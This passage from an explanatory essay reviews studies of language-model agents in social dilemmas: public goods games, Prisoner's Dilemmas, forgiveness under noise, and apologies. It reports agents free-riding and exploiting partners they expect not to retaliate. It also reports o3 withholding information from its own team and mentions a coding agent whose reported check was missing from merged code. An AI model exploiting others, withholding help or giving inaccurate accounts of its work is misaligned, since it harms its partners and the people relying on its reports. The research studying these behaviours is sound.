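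| Test | What the result would indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting alone:** give the agent the whole resource or the whole job | If it still fails, it lacks a skill that has nothing to do with partners. If it succeeds alone but fails in a group, the cause may be selfishness, distrust or miscoordination. | Working alone may be easier for other reasons, such as having all the information in one place. Restraint may also be a habit. |
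| **Shared score:** give every agent the same reward | If the group still fails, selfishness is an unlikely cause. If it now succeeds, conflicting interests were probably part of the problem. | An agent that only reads about the score may pursue something else, such as finishing its own part. |
| **Supplied calculation:** tell the agent the sustainable amount or the best action | If it improves, it was willing to cooperate but had not worked out how. If it does not, it may be unwilling, distrustful or short of another skill. | The agent may treat the number as an order, or as a norm that others will follow. |
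| **Automated partner:** let software replace the partners or do part of the agent's job | If people give as much to a computer as to a person, concern for the partner does not explain the gift. If an agent ignores requests that software sends for its partners, it may be unwilling to help. | Automation can change the workload or make the game clearer. People may also extend their social habits to machines. |
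| **Small incentive:** pay a little for the cooperative action | If cooperation rises sharply, the agent was able to cooperate but had not been inclined to. If it barely changes, the agent probably lacks a skill. | The payment also works as a hint, so it can help an agent that was confused or had overlooked the action. |
| **Changed motive:** instruct the agent to be selfish or altruistic | If the outcome changes, the agent has enough skill for its motives to matter. If the agent fails either way, it probably lacks a skill. | The instruction may contain practical advice, wear off or have no effect on the motive. Altruists may also fail by taking too little. |

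## When stronger reasoning brings more defection

In GovSim, stronger models kept the fishery going for longer. But in several other games, models that reason at length before answering cooperate less than models that don't. This is the best evidence that some failures to cooperate have a cause other than a lack of skill, because if that were the only obstacle, better reasoners would cooperate more.

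Much of the difference lies in the games. Take a public goods game in which each contributed point returns 0.4 points to each of four players, or 1.6 in total. The contribution changes the scores by

0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for the giver, and 1.6 − 1 = +0.6 for the group.

The giver loses 0.6 points whatever the others do, so a player who plays once and wants only a high score should give nothing. Careful calculation makes this easier to see. At the lake, careful calculation instead favours restraint, as long as the player can rely on the others to hold back too.

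Repetition can make contributing worthwhile in this game, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If everyone contributes until somebody stops, contributing is worth more than not contributing whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

Rehm found that reasoning helped in a commons even under severe scarcity. In the fishery that could feed only four of its five agents, groups that could make laws avoided starvation in 2.5 percent of runs. When the agents could reason at length, this rose to 27.5 percent, but all eleven successful groups avoided starvation by removing members.

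### One-shot games with no stated goal

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which people who decided quickly were more likely to cooperate, and tests whether language models follow the same pattern. In its public goods game, four players with 100 points each contribute either everything or nothing. The contributions are doubled and split equally among the players, so a player ends up with 50 fewer points by contributing than by keeping everything.

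GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, and in 33 percent when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. The reasoning seems to have favoured keeping the points, rather than just making the answers more random, because random answers would have given 50 percent. In another test, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced contributions by 57.7 percent. This is weaker evidence, since a request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong.

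Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts, running each game 100 times per model. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can keep 100 points or hand them to a partner, who receives double. In the Dictator Game, the player divides 100 points with a partner who has none and makes no choice.

| Model | Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Average gift in the Dictator Game |
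|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 49.6 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 96% | 93% | 32.1 |

The reasoning version gave less in every pair, but by widely varying amounts. Claude hardly changed in the two games where cooperation creates a joint gain, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without a reasoning mode. A model's behavior would sometimes be easier to predict from which company made it than from whether it reasoned.

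The researchers also tested groups of four with every mix of GPT-4o and o1 for ten rounds, without telling the models in advance that the game would repeat. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740, which is 81 percent less. These figures appear to be the groups' gains over keeping all their points, which could reach at most 4,000. If the points they could have kept are included, the all-o1 groups finished with about 40 percent fewer points than the all-GPT-4o groups.

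Press coverage presented the larger percentage misleadingly. SciTechDaily quotes Li as saying that the reasoning models' selfish behaviour "became contagious", dragging cooperative models down by 81 percent in collective performance. But 81 percent is the gap between all-GPT-4o groups and all-o1 groups, so it doesn't measure how o1 affects cooperative models in the same group. In evenly mixed groups, cooperation began at 57.5 percent and settled below 50, with GPT-4o cooperating less over the rounds and o1 cooperating more. Even so, GPT-4o may not have become selfish, since a fair-minded player may also stop giving to partners who give nothing.

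### Free-riding that did not pay

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to that group's project. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them among the group's members. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away.

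If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Including a separate allowance for sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes. In the table, an agent is free-riding if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average earnings per round |
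|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, and they contributed less. But free-riding didn't benefit o1-mini's agents. They earned about what they would have if nobody had ever contributed, and less than the agents of any conventional model. A selfish agent with foresight would at least try to get cooperation started in a game with 15 rounds, visible histories and sanctions. These agents were playing with copies of themselves, whereas a lone free-rider among generous partners might have done well.

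The written record of one o1-mini agent suggests how this happened. It began in the group with sanctions and contributed 10 tokens. The others punished it so heavily that it ended the round with a loss. In the next round it moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing and wrote that the others were unlikely to contribute more. It also wrote about free-riding to maximise its own payoff, so pessimism about the others only partly explains its defection.

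The title's claim that reasoning corrupts is too simple for these results. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although the last figure comes from a single erratic run. At low and medium effort, the model mostly stuck to about 10 tokens regardless of what happened, which looks more like rigidity than greed. Among the conventional models, only Llama-3.3-70B contributed over 90 percent, while the other three gave around 70 percent. The reasoning models contributed about 62 percent as much as the conventional models on average. A summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Corrupted by Reasoning*, overstates this gap by describing conventional models "like Llama-3.3-70B" as contributing over 90 percent and reasoning models as contributing less than half as much on average. The paper's ethics statement is more cautious and warns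 against treating the behaviour as evidence of intent.

The agents' stated reasons, which GPT-4o sorted into categories, also make the contrast between kind and selfish models less clear. When choosing a group, agents from the cooperative models and the increasingly defecting agents both mentioned maximising their payoff 94 percent of the time. The cooperative agents also argued for cooperation 83 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the defecting agents.

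Some of them may have been mistaken about what cooperation would earn. A Llama agent wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is wrong if each token returns 0.23, although the agent also hoped for rewards, which could have made up the difference. Andreoni noted that confused people in a one-shot public goods game can err only by giving too much. If models that answer quickly sometimes give by mistake, better reasoning will reduce their contributions without making them more selfish. Having the models play with computer partners, as Houser and Kurzban did with people, would help show how much of their giving comes from confusion.

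### Agents with orders to maximise their own points

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told every model that its objective was to maximise its total points. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. These were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a game about trusting an investor, and a game in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other.

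When these games were played once, all the recent models defected almost every time, including those that did not reason at length. The divide between reasoning and conventional models had nearly disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all models on text produced by reasoning models. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, and even it mostly kept its points in the public goods game. It had cooperated far more in Li and Shirado's games, where it had no instruction to maximise its score or think step by step.

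The researchers then added rules that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In the table, 0 percent means the players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100 percent means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

| Added rule | Gain with all six models equally common | Gain after better earners spread |
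|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition: the same partners meet again with 80 percent probability | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation: partners change, but their recent choices are visible | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator: players may let a program choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract: players may agree on payments that depend on their choices | 80% | 100% |

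For example, in Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the partner gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. Defecting then earns 1 point whatever the partner does, and cooperating earns 2. A player who had defected only for the points now cooperates for the same reason. The models usually justified their choices this way, citing their own payoff or what a rational opponent would do.

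Skill mattered again when cooperating was in a player's own interest. With a mediator, a player can delegate its choice to a program that cooperates if everyone has delegated and defects otherwise. The reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash achieved 87 percent of the possible gain, while GPT-4o achieved 24 percent. In some cases GPT-4o recognised that delegating was best but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

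The results for reputation are harder to attribute to selfish calculation. Cooperation was higher when future rounds were less likely, although this should weaken the incentive to protect one's reputation. Models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Models cited uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of their justifications, far more than under the other rules, so wariness may explain part of the shortfall in cooperation.

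In the one-shot games, the models followed the prompt correctly when they defected. Tewolde and colleagues nevertheless describe this defection as a safety concern and write of models that "fail to cooperate". It may well be a concern if users give agents similar orders.

### Selfish, obedient or wary

Calling a model selfish suggests that it prefers its own payoff in every situation. But it could also defect because its prompt tells it to maximise its score, because it is giving the textbook answer to a familiar game, or because it predicts that its partners will defect. The three experiments rule out different explanations.

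| Experiment | Obeying a selfish instruction | Giving the textbook answer | Expecting partners to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | Ruled out, because the prompt states no goal | Possible, because the prompt describes a points game in a study | Ruled out only in the Dictator Game, where the partner has no choice to make |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Mostly ruled out, although agents see their earnings and rank | Possible, because the prompt names the public goods game | Possible |
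| Tewolde and colleagues | Not ruled out, because the prompt gives this instruction | Possible: the prompt omits the games' names, but a Gemini agent recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma | Possible, but not needed to explain defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma or public goods game |

In a one-shot game, a purely selfish player defects whether or not it trusts its partner, so distrust changes the choice only of a player who would cooperate if it expected its partner to. Li and Shirado told models that the "trust level" was uncertain, which may have encouraged distrust. In the Dictator Game, the partner makes no choice, so distrust can't affect the decision, but the reasoning models still gave away less. This is good evidence that reasoning reduced their generosity, although a gift in this game moves points from one player to the other without increasing the total.

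Even so, no reasoning model in that study behaved like a consistently selfish player. DeepSeek-R1 kept its points in all 200 trials of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, yet gave away 28 of its 100 points in the dictator game. In another game, it saw one player take points from another and could give up 6 of its own points to punish the taker. It did so in all 100 trials, although it had nothing to gain. We would expect this pattern from a model that gives a textbook answer to dilemmas it recognises and follows ordinary norms of fairness elsewhere, but not from one with a standing preference for its own payoff.

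Changing how a game is presented while keeping its structure makes it easier to test whether models give textbook answers. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,535 stories about risks from AI. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival country will do. Fifteen models each played against a copy of themselves, and both copies cooperated in 47 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the self-interested equilibrium 91 percent of the time.

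The bare payoffs may also have removed good reasons to cooperate, such as the danger that an arms race poses to people outside the game. A cleaner comparison is to keep the story and add the payoffs to it. Adding them lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way. The GPT-5 models were among those that changed most, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o barely changed. For some models, part of the apparent selfishness depends on whether the situation looks like a game theory exercise.

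Comparing different games helps separate self-interest from distrust. In a Stag Hunt, even a selfish player does best by cooperating if the partner cooperates too. Gemini 3 Flash reached the best joint outcome in 18 percent of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 85 percent of Stag Hunts, which is how a self-interested player who trusts its partner might play. GPT-5.2 reached it in 59 percent of Prisoner's Dilemmas but only 31 percent of Stag Hunts, which looks more like distrust than self-interest. The comparison is rough because the games used different stories.

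Framing does not explain everything, because the models also clearly differ in disposition. With the same Prisoner's Dilemma stories, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. These differences did not match general capability, since Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, cooperated 84 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 9 percent. But "selfish" is a strange word for Grok's choices too. The stories are told by a person with a decision to make, so a model that recommends building the weapons may be putting that person's interests first, not its own.

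The payoffs of a one-shot game don't explain every case in which a reasoning model fails to cooperate. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, o3 was told to maximise the whole team's revenue, but it withheld information it could have shared at no loss to itself.

Self-interest and poor judgement can also combine in a single choice. Cobben and colleagues added a message or a contract to the Chicken stories, assuring each copy of a model that the other would give way. Going straight ahead is the most profitable reply if the other copy does give way, but both copies had received the same assurance. Crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts, as each copy tried to take advantage of the concession it expected from the other.

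## Taking a partner's mistake for selfishness

Agents, like observers, can misjudge one another's motives, and their misjudgements affect the course of the game. An agent that takes a partner's mistake for selfishness may retaliate. If the partner doesn't know why, it may retaliate in turn, and both end up defecting even though neither meant to exploit the other.

### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

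Tit-for-tat is a simple strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's last move. With the scores from the first example of that game (5, 3, 1 and 0), two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes each earn 3 points per round. In the table, player A intends to cooperate in round 2 but defects by accident.

| Round | A | B | A's score | B's score |
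|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

From round 2 on, each player keeps answering the other's last retaliation. Their scores alternate between 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5.

A second mistake can end the feud or make it worse. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate from then on. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting, for 1 point each a round, until another mistake by either player restarts the alternation.

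Let ε be the small probability that a move comes out wrong, and ignore the very rare rounds in which both players slip. The pair leaves mutual cooperation with probability 2ε a round, and leaves mutual defection with the same probability. It leaves the alternation with probability ε for mutual cooperation and ε for mutual defection. If x, y and z are the long-run shares of rounds spent in cooperation, alternation and defection, arrivals must balance departures:

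2εx = εy and 2εz = εy, so x = 1/4, y = 1/2 and z = 1/4.

The average score is therefore 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25, which is what two players would get by tossing coins. Since ε cancels out, making errors rarer only delays the decline.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after its partner defects it still cooperates with some probability. Nowak and Sigmund (1992) simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies spread. More generous players could replace strict tit-for-tat only after it had driven out the defectors. Sigmund cautioned in the magazine Discover that this shift towards generosity is not the usual outcome.

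The obvious objection is that forgiveness invites fraud. An agent could defect on purpose and pass it off as an accident, and a generous player can't tell the difference. But it can keep q low enough that pretending doesn't pay. It looks only at the partner's last move, so there are just two forms of exploitation to check:

- A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 5 in one round. In the next it scores 3 with probability q and otherwise 0. Its average is (5 + 3q)/2, which beats 3 only if q is above 1/3.
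- A partner that always defects scores 5 with probability q and otherwise 1. Its average is 1 + 4q, which beats 3 only if q is above 1/2.

The lower figure is the limit. If T, R, P and S stand for the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0, the general formula is

q_max = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

Forgiving a third of defections ends most feuds quickly. A player then retaliates against each defection with probability 2/3, so a slip leads to two retaliations on average. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two such players average about 2.97 points a round.

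The limit assumes that the game goes on indefinitely. If there is only a 90 percent chance of another round, future punishment counts for less and the limit falls to about 0.26. The limit also doesn't fully protect the forgiving player. At q = 1/3, an alternating cheat earns the same 3 points as an honest partner, but the forgiving player's average drops to about 2.2. This deters an agent that wants a high score, but not one that wants to score more than its partner.

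Timmermans (2021) describes the same trade-off in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*. The strategies that cope best with errors are generally the most forgiving, which also makes them easier to exploit. Larger rewards for cooperation ease the problem. For example, raising the score for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 raises the limit on forgiveness from 1/3 to 3/4.

Contrite tit-for-tat relies on the player who made the mistake to restore cooperation. In the table above, a contrite A would know that it had provoked B's defection in round 3, so it would cooperate in round 4 instead of defecting in return. The feud would end after one retaliation, and each player would have lost a single point. A contrite player still punishes unprovoked defections, so a partner gains nothing by pretending to defect by accident.

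However, contrition works only if the player knows it made a mistake. If B misreads A's cooperation as defection and defects in response, A sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates. The coding agent whose reported check was missing from the merged code may have been in a similar position.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared both remedies with a third, Pavlov, which switches its choice whenever its last score was low. They found that generosity worked very well with partners that had not adapted to errors, but that contrition was even more effective at quickly restoring cooperation with partners that had.

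### What people do about possible mistakes

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how 384 people handle such errors. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main versions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's, so any defection they saw from their partner might have been an accident.

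Most players gave their partners the benefit of the doubt. In the versions where self-interested players could sustain cooperation, they cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors. Once cooperation had broken down, they returned to it in 18 to 33 percent of the following rounds, compared with 6 to 28 percent without errors, a much smaller difference. Relatively few players used plain tit-for-tat. The most common cooperative strategies were to punish only after two or three defections. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists one replication of the experiment, which succeeded.

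Fudenberg and colleagues also had the players divide money with a stranger and answer questions about their motives. They conclude that strategic concerns explain the players' leniency and forgiveness better than concern for others does. Lenient strategies did well in these games, so even a selfish player had good reason to use one. An agent that never forgives may therefore be a poor strategist rather than an especially selfish one.

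### GPT-4 holds a grudge

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was such an agent. It played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with scores of 10, 8, 5 and 0, against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every later one. Changing the labels, the currency or the cover story made little difference.

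Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving and selfish. It earned GPT-4 90 points and its partner 10, whereas forgiving at once would have earned GPT-4 only 72. In theory, a selfish player should also defect throughout when everyone knows which round is the last. But with a partner that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, when constant defection would have earned 100. Its defection therefore looks more like retaliation than a fixed plan to take as much as possible.

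When the researchers then told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, so it could exploit a harmless partner. When they told it instead that its partner sometimes makes mistakes, it forgave the defection. In the 2023 preprint, it starts cooperating again in round 3, which would give each player 74 points.

The scores were the same in both cases, so the warning about mistakes must have changed either how GPT-4 interpreted the defection or what it thought it was being asked to do. The second is hard to rule out, because telling someone that their partner makes mistakes is close to telling them to be understanding. Either way, a single sentence made GPT-4 give up 16 points it would otherwise have taken.

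GPT-4's other failure clearly lowered its own score. In a game called the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it scores 10 and the other 7. If they choose different events, both score 0. People often settle this by taking turns. GPT-4's partner was a program that alternated between the two events, but GPT-4 chose football every time. They chose the same event in only half of the rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns.

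GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves but didn't use those predictions when choosing its own, much like the cooking agents that finished tasks their partners had already started. When asked during the game what its partner would do next, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards, and when asked as an outside observer, it did so from round 3. When a prompt made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began taking turns in round 5, and the pair met in 80 percent of rounds.

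The same prompt helped with human partners. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played with the version that predicted first coordinated more often and scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly but people's scores did not. Those who played with this version were also more likely to think their partner was a person.

### Newer models after one defection

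GPT-4 is long obsolete, and models of its period differed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than people when a partner defected only occasionally. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) reports that language models played generously in a tournament against 240 classic strategies.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) measured forgiveness more directly in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, using the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives the cooperation rates for four of the models. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that two copies of a model are cooperating when one defects by accident and that each sees only the previous round.

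| Model | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection | Average rounds until both cooperate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | About 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | About 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Never, without another slip |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never, without further slips |

Llama's 26 percent is close to the ideal amount of forgiveness. Claude's answers look the most cooperative, since it defects only when it has just been exploited. But that is enough to trap two copies of Claude in the same endless alternation as tit-for-tat. An observer who saw only this pattern would probably underestimate how willing both were to cooperate.

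These strategies also depend on the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added an instruction to maximise one's own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o started to defect almost constantly. We can't learn much about forgiveness from a test that includes such an instruction.

### Telling accident from intent

An agent that forgives a fixed share of defections treats a partner's first lapse and its tenth alike. If it could work out what sort of partner it had, it would not need a fixed rate. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) studied how a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, goes wrong in judging its partner. The model played 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against fixed strategies. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers measured which strategy the model thought it was facing and how likely it was to defect.

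Against tit-for-tat, the model had a wrong belief about its partner at the end of almost half the rounds. As mutual defections increased, it more often mistook its partner for one that always defects, and it retaliated against defections that only copied its own. In 94.6 percent of the rounds that ended with a wrong belief, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. It also expressed less doubt as the game went on, whether or not it was right.

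Some of this reasoning was sound. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten mutual defections, tit-for-tat and constant defection look the same. The model could tell them apart only by cooperating once and seeing how its partner responded.

Correct beliefs made the model more cooperative with tit-for-tat but less cooperative with a partner that always cooperated. Once the model was sure that such a partner would never retaliate, it usually defected. Better partner modelling prevents mistaken revenge, but it can also help an agent identify partners it can exploit.

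*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) criticises tit-for-tat and similar strategies as inflexible automata that can't infer what others are thinking. The paper's alternative, the Bayesian Reciprocator, infers a partner's preferences from its actions. It values the partner's payoff as well as its own, but only as far as it believes that the partner does the same. Because it expects some actions to be errors, it treats a defection as evidence about the partner, not proof. In simulated evolution, it sustained cooperation at a wider range of error rates than earlier strategies did.

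A simplified example shows why a partner's history matters. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and 5 percent of its moves are the opposite of what it intended. Each cooperative move multiplies the odds that it is a cooperator by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each defection divides them by 19. If the partner defects in the first round, the odds are 19 to 1 that it is a defector. If it defects after four cooperative rounds, the odds are still 6,859 to 1 that it is a cooperator, so the defection was probably a mistake. However, this calculation considers only two kinds of partner, and it would give the wrong answer for a third kind that cooperates until it is trusted and then starts taking advantage.

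### Saying sorry

An agent that has made a mistake can also say so. At the GovSim lake, Luke had been over-harvesting but cut his catch after the others talked to him, which they could not have done in a game without communication. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether apologies have a similar effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, and then asked for their next moves. The table covers cases in which only one copy had defected and that copy then apologised.

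| Model | Offender then cooperated | Victim then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini copies that exploited their partner and apologised almost always acted in line with their apology, yet more than half of their victims defected anyway. The victims were copies of the same model, so they distrusted an apology they would have honoured themselves. Mistral's apologies deserved less trust. Mistral apologised even after being exploited. In all 30 such cases where the copies knew only the latest outcome, both apologised and then both defected.

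Actions may convince a partner more than words. In one test in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly chose quantities. When the experimenters made one agent choose too high a quantity, the other raised its own from 3.75 to 5. It returned to 3.75 as soon as the first agent cut its quantity to 2.5.

Ufeoshi and colleagues also let an apologising agent take over some of its victim's penalty points. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, mutual cooperation followed when an agent apologised this way after a one-sided defection, but with Claude and Mistral it did not. The agents chose when to take over points, so doing so may not have caused the cooperation. It is still another way to deal with an agent that only pretends to err. In the standard version of this game, defecting against a cooperator saves 2 penalty points, so an offender that takes over more than 2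 of its victim's points loses more than it gained by defecting.
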